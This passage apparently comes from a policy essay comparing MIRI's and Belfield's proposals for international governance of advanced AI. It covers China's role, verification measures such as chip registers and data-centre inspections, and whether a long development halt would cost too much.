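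The two plans also treat China differently. MIRI would give China half the votes on the Executive Council. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase. He argues that China would have less to fear from an allied project than from a purely American one, because so many partners would notice preparations for a surprise attack. But China might still see the allied project as a larger group of countries racing against it.

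If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it hardly matters whether a company, a government or an alliance builds one. But if careful testing can show that a system is safe, a halt lasting decades would give up a great deal, including medical treatments that more capable AI might discover. Governments can start a register of advanced chips or practise inspecting one another's data centres before they settle whether advanced AI can be made safe. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development would require much the same equipment and rules as stopping it.
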